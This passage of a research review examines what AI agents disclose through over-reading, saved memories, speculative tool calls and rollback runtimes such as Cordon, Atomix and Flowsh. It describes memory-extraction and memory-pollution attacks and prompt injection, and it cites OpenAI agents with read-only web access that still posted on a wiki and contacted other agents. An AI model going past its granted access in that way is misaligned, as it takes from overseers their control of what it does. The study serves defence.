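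The researchers invented the private records and planted them where an agent was likely to find them. Ngong and colleagues placed theirs so that a careless agent would come across them during normal work. The rates therefore show how agents behave when unneeded private data is easy to find, and Dana can't use them to estimate how often an agent would read more than it needs in her own mailbox. The tools were simulations or private copies of websites, and the researchers or their experts judged which data the agent needed.

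Many of the figures also depend on what a language model counts as a leak. Ngong and colleagues found violations in 61% of GPT-4.1's tasks when they searched its runs for keywords, and in 92% when they used a model grader. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and a model grader may flag things that people would accept, so the true figure is uncertain. El Yagoubi and colleagues asked an expert to check 100 of the leaks they had detected, and the expert confirmed 94. *PrivacyPeek*'s figures for over-reading are more reliable because a program checked the tools' results for listed items. But a model graded the agent's replies to follow-up questions, and in an average of 13% of all tasks, the grader found a protected fact that the program had not recorded the agent reading. The agent may have guessed some of these facts or inferred them from permitted data.

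These tests can miss leaks that build up from several harmless-looking pieces. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, reports that every benchmark it covers tests a single part of the system, such as its tools or its memory. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the tests above came out in late 2025, and both companies have released stronger ones since. Stronger models may over-read less, but a draft still won't list what the agent read unless a developer requires it.

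### What a refused task leaves in memory

Suppose Dana's agent saves the note "Dana is travelling to Minneapolis for cancer treatment" while preparing her trip. She refuses the draft, but the note stays unchanged. Months later she asks for help with a holiday, and the runtime retrieves the note and adds it to the context. The agent might suggest hotels in Minneapolis. It might also search the web for holidays suitable during chemotherapy, which would send a search company a detail from the task she refused.

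Ding and colleagues describe how stored information gains this kind of influence. A saved preference can fill in the details of a tool call unnoticed, and an old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the agent's search better.

Notes can also become less accurate over time. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed notes as software repeatedly extracted and merged them, and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were only planned. In one example, a woman's plan to start an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Similarly, a note that Dana was considering treatment in Minneapolis could become a record of treatment. In a separate test, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised failure rates on later tasks by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model.

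An agent may save material that the user has never seen. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested agents that run in the background, where they can come across misleading social posts. Routine saving could move that content into long-term memory, and the saved content then affected what the agent did in a new session. If an agent saves what it has read before it asks for approval, the same could happen even when the user refuses the task.

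Few studies address how to undo such changes. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents and memory, and only 27 offered rollback, compared with 269 that covered retrieving stored information. The 27 cover three abilities: restoring an earlier state of the memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Only restoring the memory would remove Dana's note.

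The 6% is a share of the 435 works, which include surveys, benchmarks and older psychology papers as well as working systems, so it doesn't measure how many agents have an undo function. Some products also let users delete individual memories by hand. The count is approximate, because two people who classified the same sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. Such disagreements couldn't close the gap between 27 and 269, though, and Ding and colleagues had searched specifically for work on rollback. None of the works reported how well recovery worked after a memory was corrupted.

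Stored notes can also reach other people. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what an outsider could extract from an agent just by sending it messages. With all five models they tried, every attempt recovered all the memory records the agent had retrieved for that message. Attempts on a small document collection usually recovered something but seldom everything. A reviewer of the original draft couldn't have noticed this leak, because it happens in a later conversation with somebody else. The leak matters most when several people share an agent.

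These experiments used deliberate attacks. When Huang and colleagues repeated their tool-call tests without the wording designed to extract data, leaks fell to between 0% and 7% of attempts. In ordinary operation, an agent can use private data internally without revealing it.

### Whether reading is a harm in itself

Dana chose the agent, connected it to her mailbox and gave it a task that depended on the appointment letter, so it would be odd for her to complain that it read the letter. El Yagoubi and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish between using more data than a task needs, which raises the risk of a breach, and an actual breach, in which the data reaches someone with no right to it. Their experiment mainly measures unneeded use, and they don't claim that every case of it is a breach.

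The objection is convincing for the letter itself, which supplied the date and the address. How far it extends beyond the letter depends partly on how long the text is kept. Little of it remains after a refused task if the model provider deletes its input after answering and the runtime keeps no log. But if either company keeps the text for months, a hacker, a court order or a curious employee could still expose it.

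It also depends on who can see the data. If the model runs on Dana's own laptop, the data might not reach anyone else. If her employer supplies the agent, the employer's administrators may be able to read the logs. The leave request could then omit her illness, as she wanted, while the employer's logs contained the letter that explains it. Dana could approve the email without learning that the letter was in the logs.

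Finally, the reading must have been necessary, which is hard to judge. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a request in everyday language doesn't specify which data it requires, and that developers must often grant access before anyone knows. Dana's agent can't find the appointment letter without looking through some irrelevant messages. Searching for the clinic's name is reasonable, but opening her biopsy results to book a flight isn't. Her refusal doesn't make the search unnecessary, since the agent needed the date to prepare anything. The section on court cases and data-protection law covers what the law requires of such reading.

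Dana can influence these conditions when she chooses an agent and connects her mailbox, or if the agent asks before it opens a new source. If it asked "May I read your messages from the clinic?", she could still keep them private by refusing. To avoid asking her about every message, the agent would need permission that covers a sender, a folder or a range of dates, and the runtime would have to enforce it.

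## Experiments on outside requests the agent later abandons

Dana's agent used the answer to its clinic search, but some runtimes also send requests whose answers the agent never uses. These abandoned requests are easier to study than refused drafts because the runtime records which results the agent used. In the main experiments below, a program selects which calls to keep, and no person approves or refuses anything.

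### Why runtimes send requests early

An agent normally waits for each tool's result before it does anything else. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites measurements in which tools took 35% to 61% of an agent's total time. Delays matter most in spoken conversation. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest delay that still feels natural at about one second, and reasoning and tool calls can add several seconds.

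Speculative calls use time that would otherwise be spent waiting. In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a small, fast model receives the same prompt as the main model and predicts which tool the main model will call. The runtime starts that call immediately, so it is already under way if the main model then makes the same call.

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict their own next tool call, and counted a prediction as correct only if the tool's name and all the arguments matched. Training raised the average success rate from 44% to 61% for one small model and from 49% to 66% for another, so even the trained models guessed wrong more than a third of the time. Some wrong guesses may disclose little extra, since a search that differs from the real one by a single word still counts as wrong.

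The time saved by early tool calls varies a lot. Hooper and colleagues made agents on large cloud models 1.3 to 1.7 times faster. But *ETA* (2026) found that models often keep reasoning after the tool's result has arrived. That reasoning took 39% of the total time, nine times as much as early tool calls could save.

Designers of these systems guard mostly against wrong guesses that change data. Hooper and colleagues sort tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. Their runtime runs the read-only tools early and holds the others until a commit point, which a program sets once the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) run speculative calls in isolated copies of the files and keep the changes only after checking them. *AOSpec* (2026) rules out speculation on any call whose effects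 the runtime can't isolate, though the effects it discusses are changes to files and running programs.

None of these safeguards is meant to limit what a search company learns from the agent's queries. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* describes web search as "cheap and stateless", and *SPECMEM* (2026) treats a wrong read-only call as one that merely "wastes work". Both descriptions are fair from the agent's side, because the agent can discard a useless result.

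### The lease example

In Mohammadi and colleagues' lease example from the theory section, the user asks only about the penalty for leaving early, and the agent answers from a search on tenants' law. The runtime also searches for available apartments and follows a second line of guesses through eviction law to the service that quotes loan rates, but the agent uses none of these results.

The user never mentioned eviction or debt, but someone who read all the requests together would think the user might be losing their home and need to borrow money. This may be false, because people also break leases to take a job in another city. The companies that receive the requests can't tell the agent's guess from the user's own concern.

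A speculative call can also influence the conversation. In the example, the chat looks harmless throughout. The runtime looks up registered letters while still answering the first question, and the user's next question, about posting a tracked letter, is based on that material.

### How the experiments worked

Mohammadi and colleagues built a runtime with five tools for searching the web, documents, calendars, customer records and email. The tools were mock-ups in most of the tests. For each task, a language model first proposed calls that might be useful, typically eight, and estimated how likely it was to need each one. It then settled on a plan.

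Each task had a hidden label naming a sensitive topic in an area such as health, employment or debt. A second model, the adversary, was given only what the outside services would have received and a list of all the possible labels, and had to pick one. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which it picked correctly. The main adversary was Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

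The researchers ran three main tests. In the first, they wrote 30 tasks and fixed the agent's plans in advance. In the second, a model planned the same 30 tasks. The third was a paired replay of 150 tasks. The planner worked through each task three times, and the researchers ran the 450 saved sets of proposals through each of twelve policies for handling speculative calls. Differences between policies therefore couldn't come from differences in the planner's proposals.

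| Policy | Fixed plans, 30 tasks | Model planner, 30 tasks | Paired replay, 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every speculative call | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Send only calls from read-only tools | 97% | 49% | 12.4% |
| Send only calls from tools on an allow-list | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Send everything, then scrub the record | 97% | 50% | 10.4% |
| Remove personal details from free text before sending | Not tested | 47% | 11.8% |
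| Block calls containing text from a list of sensitive sources | Not tested | 33% | 7.8% |
| The same, tracked field by field | Not tested | Not tested | 7.1% |
| Refuse any call with a sensitive label | 44% | 31% | 7.8% |
| Defer calls the agent will probably not need | Not tested | 32% | 8.0% |
| Rewrite sensitive queries in general terms | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Answer from a local substitute | 42% | 0% | 0% |
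| Don't speculate | 44% | 34% | 8.0% |

Random guessing would score about 3% in the first two tests and 0.7% in the third, which had 150 labels to choose from.

### How much speculation adds

With fixed plans, speculation raised recovery from 44% to 97%. The agent sent about four calls per task instead of one, and everything else stayed the same, so the extra calls account for the rise. This is good evidence that abandoned calls can reveal a topic that the used call leaves unclear, but it doesn't show how often a model would generate such calls by itself.

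The increase was much smaller with a model planner, from 34% to 49%, and the margins of error overlap. In the paired replay, the increase was from 8.0% to 10.4%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Mohammadi and colleagues say the difference is smaller because the replay, unlike the first test, doesn't hold the agent's chosen plan constant. Another likely reason is that the call the agent uses often already names the topic, so the abandoned calls add little.

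In the two tests with a model planner, rewriting and local substitution did better than not speculating at all, apparently because they hid calls the agent used as well as calls it abandoned. If the agent decides it needs a call that the runtime has already answered from a local substitute, the prototype keeps that answer and never contacts the real service. Rewritten calls seem to have worked the same way. In another run of the 150 tasks, the local-substitute policy sent nothing to outside services, so the adversary had nothing to read. An agent restricted in this way can't complete tasks that require an outside service, such as booking a flight.

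### Why restrictions on tools hardly help

A read-only limit has almost no effect because the calls that reveal information are searches, which are read-only. An allow-list fails because the developer has approved the search tool, so the runtime allows any query the agent sends. Scrubbing the record afterwards made almost no difference, as expected from the argument about erasure in the theory section.

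In the replay, the read-only limit scored slightly worse than no limit. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the difference as real (p = 0.035), but they compared eleven policies against the same baseline, so one p-value that low could easily occur by chance.

The filter that removed personal details before a request was sent looked for things like names and phone numbers in free text, so it would miss a phrase like "time off work during chemotherapy." It also skipped structured fields, such as the name of the document collection to search. A more elaborate policy, in which developers declare what kinds of sensitive data each service may receive, did no better, at 13.1%, because it allowed a sensitive query to go to any service approved for that kind of data.

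The researchers hid one part of the requests at a time in nine tasks to find out which part revealed the most. The adversary identified all nine topics from the t

ools' names and the text of the queries, five from the names and destinations, and three from the names alone. Replacing every web address with a neutral one in the 150 tasks made no clear difference.

### Five decisions before a call leaves

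Mohammadi and colleagues place a monitor in front of outgoing calls, and it makes one of five decisions about each. The table shows each decision applied to the chemotherapy search that Dana's runtime sent on a guess. The rewritten wording is invented.

| Decision | What the search company receives | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | "Time off work during chemotherapy" | Specific results, early |
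| Rewrite | "Rules on taking leave from work" | General results, early |
| Substitute locally | Nothing | Whatever a stored copy of leave rules contains |
| Defer | Nothing, unless the agent later chooses this search | Nothing yet |
| Block | Nothing | A notice that the policy forbids the call |

The monitor applies the developer's preset rules in order. It first blocks the call if web search is not a permitted tool or the search company is not a permitted destination. It then checks the planner's estimate of how likely the agent is to need the call. If the developer requires a 70% chance for speculative calls and the planner estimates 40% for this one, the monitor defers it. Dana's agent never chooses that line of work, so the query is never sent.

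If the estimate had been 80%, the monitor would have checked the label next. "Chemotherapy" should count as sensitive, so the monitor would have rewritten the query. A query without a sensitive label might still go to a local substitute if the developer requires one for outside services. The monitor also defers calls once a task has used up its allowance of sensitive requests, and it defers or blocks calls with a missing label. It allows all other calls.

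Deferral works well for the chemotherapy search because the agent doesn't need it. But if the monitor held the search for the clinic's address for a few seconds, the agent would then choose it, and the query would still go out before Dana had seen a draft. To prevent that disclosure, the runtime would have to wait for Dana rather than for the agent. The software company Unique has an experimental feature like this, Query Review, which shows the user the proposed queries in a form before the search, according to Unique's *Experimental Features*.

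The required confidence level is adjustable. At 30%, the agent in the paired replay sent 5.4 calls per task and recovery was 12%, no better than with no policy. At 90%, it sent about one call per task and recovery was 6%. These figures are rough, since the paper gives recovery at the 70% setting as 8.0% in one place and 4.7% in another, for what appears to be the same test.

### Rewording queries the agent needs

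A monitor that rewrites a query can make it too vague to be useful. The query "Clinics in Minneapolis" omits "oncology" but may not return the right address. Another approach is to train the agent to word its own queries more discreetly.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adversary who saw only an agent's web queries could work out facts from a company's private documents. They used 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined such documents with public web pages. In one example, an agent searched twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic and then for something else involving the figure 15%. Each query was harmless alone, but together they suggested that the supermarket's online traffic had grown by 15%.

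An agent on a small Qwen model leaked at least part of a private fact in 34% of tasks. Telling it to be careful reduced this to 26%, mainly because it searched the web less. Training it only to complete more tasks raised the leak rate to 52%. When the training also penalised queries that revealed private information, the leak rate fell to 6.5%. The agent then completed 58% of the tasks, up from 49%. It made more web searches but named the company in 17% of them, down from 43%.

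Leak rates were higher when a model that had played no part in the training did the checking, but they still fell, from 52% of tasks before training to 14% after. These tasks deliberately made private facts useful for the next search, so ordinary requests would probably leak less. But the tasks include queries the agent needed, which a monitor can't simply drop.

### What the time saved costs

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that, with real searches on DuckDuckGo, speculation cut the median task time from 8.4 seconds to 7.9, or about 5%. The searches took about a third of a second, while the model spent about eight seconds planning. Tasks with at least three early calls saved more time, falling from 5.0 to 4.4 seconds, and rewriting the queries kept most of that gain.

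In the DuckDuckGo test, recovery was 30% without speculation and 39% with it. Speculation saved half a second, which is a small benefit for that increase, though a voice assistant that calls several slow services would save more time. Local substitutes revealed nothing, but they made the median task slightly slower than it was without speculation.

The policies made little difference to answer quality. Success rates, as graded by a model, ranged from 77% to 83%, and the margins of error all overlapped. The agent that didn't speculate scored highest. Because the tools were mock-ups, the test may understate how much a vague query or a poor substitute would harm a real task.

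### Logs and other observers

Anyone who can read the runtime's own log may also learn what a request was about. An adversary model given that log, with each value cut to 20 characters, identified the topic in 24% of trials across all the policies, compared with 26% when the same model read the full requests. Shortening the entries therefore gave almost no protection. In Dana's case, an administrator at the company that runs her agent could learn about chemotherapy from a search that she never requested and the agent never used.

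Someone who could see only the network traffic did barely better than chance, at 4%. With a shared cache, an attacker who already had the list of possible topics identified all nine in a small test, but one who had to learn the signs from other tasks identified none.

### How far the figures apply

The main limitation is that the researchers generated most of the tasks from templates about sensitive topics, so nearly every task had something to reveal, while most real requests don't. In a check on 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tests, the adversary could also answer "none". The adversary identified the topic in 75% of the 20 sensitive tasks when the runtime sent everything. But it also named a sensitive topic in 33% of the 46 neutral tasks, so an observer may often draw false conclusions about people.

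The list of labels helps the adversary. When it had to name the topic without one, recovery across all policies fell from 33% to 13%, even with credit for answers close in meaning. A search company doesn't have a list of 30 topics that is certain to include the right one, but a large company could have years of queries to learn from, which may be more useful. A simple statistical program trained on labelled examples from the same tasks reached 65%.

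The planner abandoned 82% of its calls in the 30 tasks and 89% in the 150 tasks. These rates are high because the design proposes about eight calls and uses one or two. A runtime that predicts only the next call, as in the work by Ji and colleagues, would send fewer unwanted requests. The 89% rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of an ordinary agent's searches that go to waste.

The software that labelled the queries was also weak. It labelled every query "intent-revealing" regardless of content, and so agreed with Claude Opus 4.7's labels only 31% of the time. This may explain some of rewriting's success, since software that labels everything as sensitive won't miss much. Labelling sensitive queries as public is more dangerous. Changing about a fifth of the sensitive labels to "public" raised recovery from near zero to 6% with rewriting and 8% with local substitutes, still below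 the 12% for sending everything.

Finally, the figures leave out the company that runs the model, which may see all the guesses before the monitor does.

The policies ranked in much the same order with two weaker adversary models, and real DuckDuckGo searches gave the same results as the mock-ups, 49% without a policy and 4% with rewriting. The ranking is therefore more dependable than any single percentage.

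### From abandoned calls to refused drafts

None of the experiments included a person who refused a draft, but their results allow a rough estimate of what an adversary could still recover after a refusal. If Dana rejects the whole trip, the fair baseline is no request at all, where an adversary could only guess. In the 30 tasks with a model planner, guessing achieves 3% recovery, adding the calls the agent used raises it to 34%, and adding the abandoned calls raises it to 49%. About two thirds of the increase therefore comes from calls that worked as intended, compared with about three quarters in the paired replay.

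By this estimate, turning off speculation would prevent less than half of the disclosure from a refused draft. The estimate assumes that an observer treats a query the same way whether or not the user later approves the result. That seems safe, because the search company usually doesn't learn of the refusal.

Independent work on ordinary tool calls found a smaller effect. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people and had an agent do four tasks for each, using real tools on 25 servers. Four models then tried to infer 17 facts about each person from the calls. They were right 26% of the time, compared with 18% when they guessed without seeing any calls. Linking a person's four tasks raised accuracy to 33%. The models almost never recovered names and similar identifiers, getting 35 right out of 16,000.

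Duan and colleagues' figures are for inferring lasting facts about a person, many of them unrelated to the task, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues' figures are for inferring the task's topic, which is what matters in Dana's case. It is much easier to tell that someone is looking for an oncology clinic than to work out their income from that search.

*Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) shows how a single call can reveal sensitive information. In its example, a home agent checking the weather at a doctor's office sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. The paper's early tests suggest that most calls from a prototype home agent contain personal or sensitive details, but the analysis was unfinished.

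### Speculation in products

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues or published a reply to them, although their code is public. There also seems to be no public count of how many deployed agents speculate. The available evidence comes from two coding assistants, both of which are cautious.

Qwen Code, a coding agent, predicts what the user will type next and can start acting on that prediction before the user accepts it. Qwen's *Followup Suggestions* lists this early execution as experimental and off by default. Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* describes a gate that limits which tools may run and a temporary layer that holds any file changes.

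Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature, according to *Speculation System*, an outside analysis of its source code. Only Anthropic's staff could use it in the version described. The agent could read local files and edit temporary copies, but speculation stopped as soon as the agent tried to search the web, fetch a page or use an outside service. The model still ran on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic received the speculative work.

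In this design, the user's decision is the commit point. If the user accepts the suggestion, the software copies the edited files into the project, and if the user types something else, it deletes them. The agent hasn't searched the web, so no search company has received a query. Working without web searches is practical for code, where most of what the agent needs is already on the user's computer, but Dana's agent would have had to stop at its first search for the clinic.

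## Experiments with software that delays or reverses an agent's actions

Claude Code's speculation feature keeps file edits in a temporary copy until the user decides whether to accept them. Some research runtimes do something similar for whole tasks, including messages, database changes and bookings, so that a program or a person can still stop them. Two of these, Cordon and Atomix, came out in 2026 with detailed tests. Both prevent many side effects but let some requests reach outside companies before anyone has approved them.

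### Cordon's shadow copy and outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a computer outage. The agent reads log files that happen to contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the team on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message could include something derived from the key, and a check that examines one step at a time can easily miss this.

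Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. Cordon attaches each tool call to the current task. If a tool can't describe what it affects, Cordon rejects the call or records it as outside its control.
2. If a call changes files, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent sees its own edits when it reads the files again, but the real files stay as they were.
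3. If a call would send something out, Cordon puts it in an outbox, along with its destination and any approval it still needs.
4. Cordon records which results derive from which data. A summary of the log stays linked to the log even if the key no longer appears in it.
5. At the end, a program checks the files, the outbox and the links together. If they satisfy the developer's policy, Cordon updates the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both. If the policy requires a person's approval for a message, it stays in the outbox until that person answers.

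In the outage example, the links run from the log to the summary to the message, so the check can stop the message.

Dana's agent saved her leave request as a draft in her work mailbox, where the email provider and possibly her employer could see it. Cordon's outbox would have kept the message in the runtime's own storage, so neither of them would have had a copy when she refused to approve it.

### Forty-five risky workflows

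Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The risks were changes to sensitive files, the same changes made through a command, messages containing secrets, uploads of data derived from secrets, and mass deletions. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Set-up | Stopped before taking effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
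| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters based on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one task, the agent ran a helper command that looked routine but also added data to the remote login settings. The request didn't reveal this change, but the shadow copy did. In another task, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed.

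Cordon didn't noticeably reduce performance on ordinary work. Agents completed 90% of a sample of customer-service tasks with it and 87.5% without it, and they completed every task in a command-line sample either way. Cordon discarded a failed step in about four milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the usual version-control software, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't continue in any of those 15 trials.

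The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same team wrote the runtime and the tasks, and the risks match rules that Cordon enforces. The adapters also imitate the strategies of existing defences rather than running the products themselves. The result shows that some harmful combinations are hard to spot from any single step, but an ordinary search for a clinic wouldn't have counted as a failure in any of the 45 tasks.

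An intercepted action goes ahead only if it is approved. When Chen and colleagues timed the tasks with every request approved, Cordon raised 45 approval requests, and the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

### How Atomix sorts actions

Cordon is designed to delay every outgoing action, but Atomix carries some out immediately. Mohammadi and colleagues have developers write an adapter of about 17 lines for each tool, which puts the tool's effects into one of three main classes.

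| Class | Examples | While the agent works | If the program commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation, database update | The action runs, and the agent gets the real result | The result stands | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Bufferable | Some file changes | The action waits, and the agent gets a notice that it is staged | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |
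| Irreversible | Email, money transfer | The action waits, and the agent gets a notice that it is queued | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |

"Reversible" has a loose meaning here, which includes purchases that someone can cancel for a fee and reservations that the other company has already seen. Neither would pass Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact reversal.

Atomix also needs a rule for when a transaction may commit. The orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, seals the transaction T once all its tool calls have finished, and the agent can then add nothing more. Each transaction has a logical time e(T), and each resource r, such as a booking, has a marker called its frontier. The program commits T only if

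frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

Suppose agent A starts changing a booking at time 5 and agent B starts at time 6. B's transaction can't commit until the booking's frontier reaches 6, and the orchestrator moves it there only after A's transaction has finished. If A has changed something that B read, B must start again from the new data. In tests with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, while agents without transactions made about five per run.

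This rule works better when a program decides quickly. If A's transaction is waiting for Dana's approval, B also has to wait until she decides or the orchestrator cancels A's transaction.

### Unwanted emails and injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix would hold back an email when the task it belonged to failed. They used five causes of failure: a broken tool, an abandoned branch, outdated data, a veto just before commit and a timeout. They ran each method through 100 trials per cause, for a total of 500 trials in which it could wrongly send an email.

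| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards, as in a saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the wrong class for email | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay restores the agent to a saved state and runs it again from there, which can't recall an email and may send it twice. Compensation does badly because a sent email can't be undone.

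Of the five causes, the veto is the closest to a user's refusal. It was also the easiest to handle, since only the set-up without transactions sent emails after a veto. Atomix's advantage over sagas and checkpoint replay came from the other four causes, such as a tool that broke partway through. To handle a refusal, nearly any software that waits for the decision before sending is enough.

Another test measured recovery from faults. Agents running on GPT-4.1 attempted 30 customer-service tasks for a retailer, and each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or half-finished changes. Atomix had clean successes on 57% of tasks, checkpoint replay on 53% (one task fewer) and the other six methods on between 0% and 7%. In a small trial without faults, Atomix succeeded on six of ten tasks, so it seems to have recovered from most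 of the damage.

Real tools fail less than 30% of the time. The gap between methods also depends on the tasks. On browser tasks with the same 30% fault rate, locks with a log and rollback reached 48%, close behind Atomix at 57%. Separate runs suggest that transactions help most when a tool completes an action but its reply is lost, because a simple retry may then repeat the action.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. In a separate test, it committed all 22 invalid actions that the researchers gave it, but none after they added a check just before commit. A developer could presumably make the software wait for a person's decision at that same point.

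### A refused travel booking

In the holiday example from the first section, Atomix aborts because a booking fails. Suppose instead that the flight, hotel and car reservations all succeed, and that a check before commit asks the traveller, who refuses:

1. The agent reserves the flight, then the hotel, then the car. Atomix sends each request immediately and records how to cancel it. The three companies return real confirmations.
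2. The agent asks to send the email. Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. The orchestrator seals the transaction, and the traveller refuses.
4. Atomix discards the email, then cancels the car, the hotel and the flight, in that order.

| What remains | Who has it or bears it | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled reservations, with the traveller's name and dates | The airline, the hotel and the car company | Holding the reservations until approval |
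| A cancellation fee | The traveller | Holding the hotel reservation, or choosing a free one |
| Searches for fares, rooms and cars | The companies that answered them | Asking the traveller before searching |
| A booking made elsewhere because the last room seemed taken | Another customer | Holding the hotel reservation |
| A record of the reservations and the held email | Whoever runs Atomix | Keeping less in the log |

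Before commit, the email leaves nothing outside the runtime, but the companies can already see the reservations. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this and call it "the price of supporting unmodified providers", because Atomix works with companies that have changed nothing on their side.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases like the other customer's, in which the runtime compensates for an action but an outside consequence remains. The runtime never issued that customer's booking, so it has nothing to cancel.

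After an abort, Atomix labels each effect "clean" if it was cancelled successfully, or "unresolved" if the cancellation failed or left a cost, such as the hotel's fee. In a test where compensations failed 30% of the time, 43 of 600 transactions ended with an unresolved effect, and Atomix flagged all 43. A developer could show the traveller the unresolved effects, much as Gray wanted users to be able to read what still needed reversing. But the cancelled flight would count as clean even though the airline still has the traveller's name, because the label covers only the booking.

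The developer could instead class hotel reservations as irreversible, so that the agent makes none before approval. The agent would then have no confirmation to show the traveller, and the room might be gone by the time they agreed. The better choice depends partly on how often travellers refuse. If one in five refuses and cancelling costs $30, reserving early costs an average of $6 a trip. That may be worth paying when few rooms are left in town, but not when the hotel is half empty.

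### Why a question can't wait in the outbox

The runtime can't queue the fare query for approval and report that to the agent, as it does with an email, because the agent needs the fare to prepare an itinerary and only the airline can supply it. A shadow copy doesn't help either, because it requires data the runtime already has, such as files.

The Cordon runtime's underlying model counts a network request as an outgoing action, but the prototype lets read-only operations run without waiting. The prototype blocks network access for commands by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, a local proxy (a program that relays traffic) lets the tool reach the hosts on a list and records the traffic. A search company on the list therefore receives the query during the task. Atomix, the other runtime, sends reservations early partly because the agent needs the real confirmations.

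Saving and restoring the agent's whole working environment has the same limit. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return the files and programs in an agent's sandbox (an isolated environment) to an earlier state, but it does not undo changes on remote machines.

Asking the user to approve each query first is possible but awkward, because one query often depends on the result of another. Dana's agent can't look for a hotel until it knows which day her flight arrives, or for a coach until it knows the hour, so she would have to approve the three queries one by one. Alternatively, she could approve a range of queries in advance, such as searches for any fare from Denver to Minneapolis that month, and the runtime would have to keep the agent within that range. Stored data can replace some queries. A timetable on her laptop would give the flight times, but not the price or whether a seat was free.

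*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside companies' services also change, by accepting an identifier for each task and being able to reverse everything done under it. Changes would be tentative or possible to offset with a later action, and an agent could work in a private copy of the service's data. This would leave much less to clean up after the travel cancellation, but if the airline hosted the private copy, it would still receive the agent's questions.

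### Runtimes that check outside reads

Several runtimes published since June 2026 treat a request for information as an action that needs checking before it is sent, but not all do. *SPECMEM*, from October, lets developers mark read-only calls, and calls whose effects can be compensated for, as safe to run early.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that use a computer's command line. The runtime handles files and network requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't recall a request. It collects a command's file changes in a separate layer, then applies or discards them together. It checks every network request before sending it, including GET requests, which normally only fetch a page, because the address alone can carry data to the server. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access still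 posted text on a public wiki and contacted other agents.

Flowsh gives data two labels, one for whether it came from a trusted source and one for who may read it. Each command picks up the labels of everything it opens. If a request breaks the policy, Flowsh does not send it and reports the blocked destination to the agent. The agent can then ask the user to allow that destination for one more command.

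Whether Flowsh would have stopped Dana's clinic search depends on how it labels her appointment letter. The policy in the tests allows a request if the destination is allowed to read the data or if everything that influenced the request is trusted. If Flowsh labels the letter as trusted, the search for an oncology clinic goes out without her approval, however private the letter is. If it labels the letter as untrusted because it came from outside, Flowsh blocks the search and she can refuse it. The exception for trusted sources makes sense against prompt injection, where an attacker has to influence the request, but it also allows ordinary disclosures like Dana's. In the 15 test runs that used confidential data from trusted sources only, Flowsh asked for no approvals. Developers can remove the exception, though Kim and colleagues expect more approval requests if they do.

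They tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, and ran each three times.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox that asks about every call it can't guarantee is safe | 96% | 6.7 |
| Flowsh, with someone to answer | 88% | 1.2 |
| Flowsh, with nobody to answer | 59% | 0 |

When nobody was available to answer approval requests, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks, but it also stopped much of the legitimate work. In 18 of the 21 failed runs, it had blocked a network request or a call to a connected tool that would otherwise have needed approval. These failures suggest that agents rely heavily on access to outside systems.

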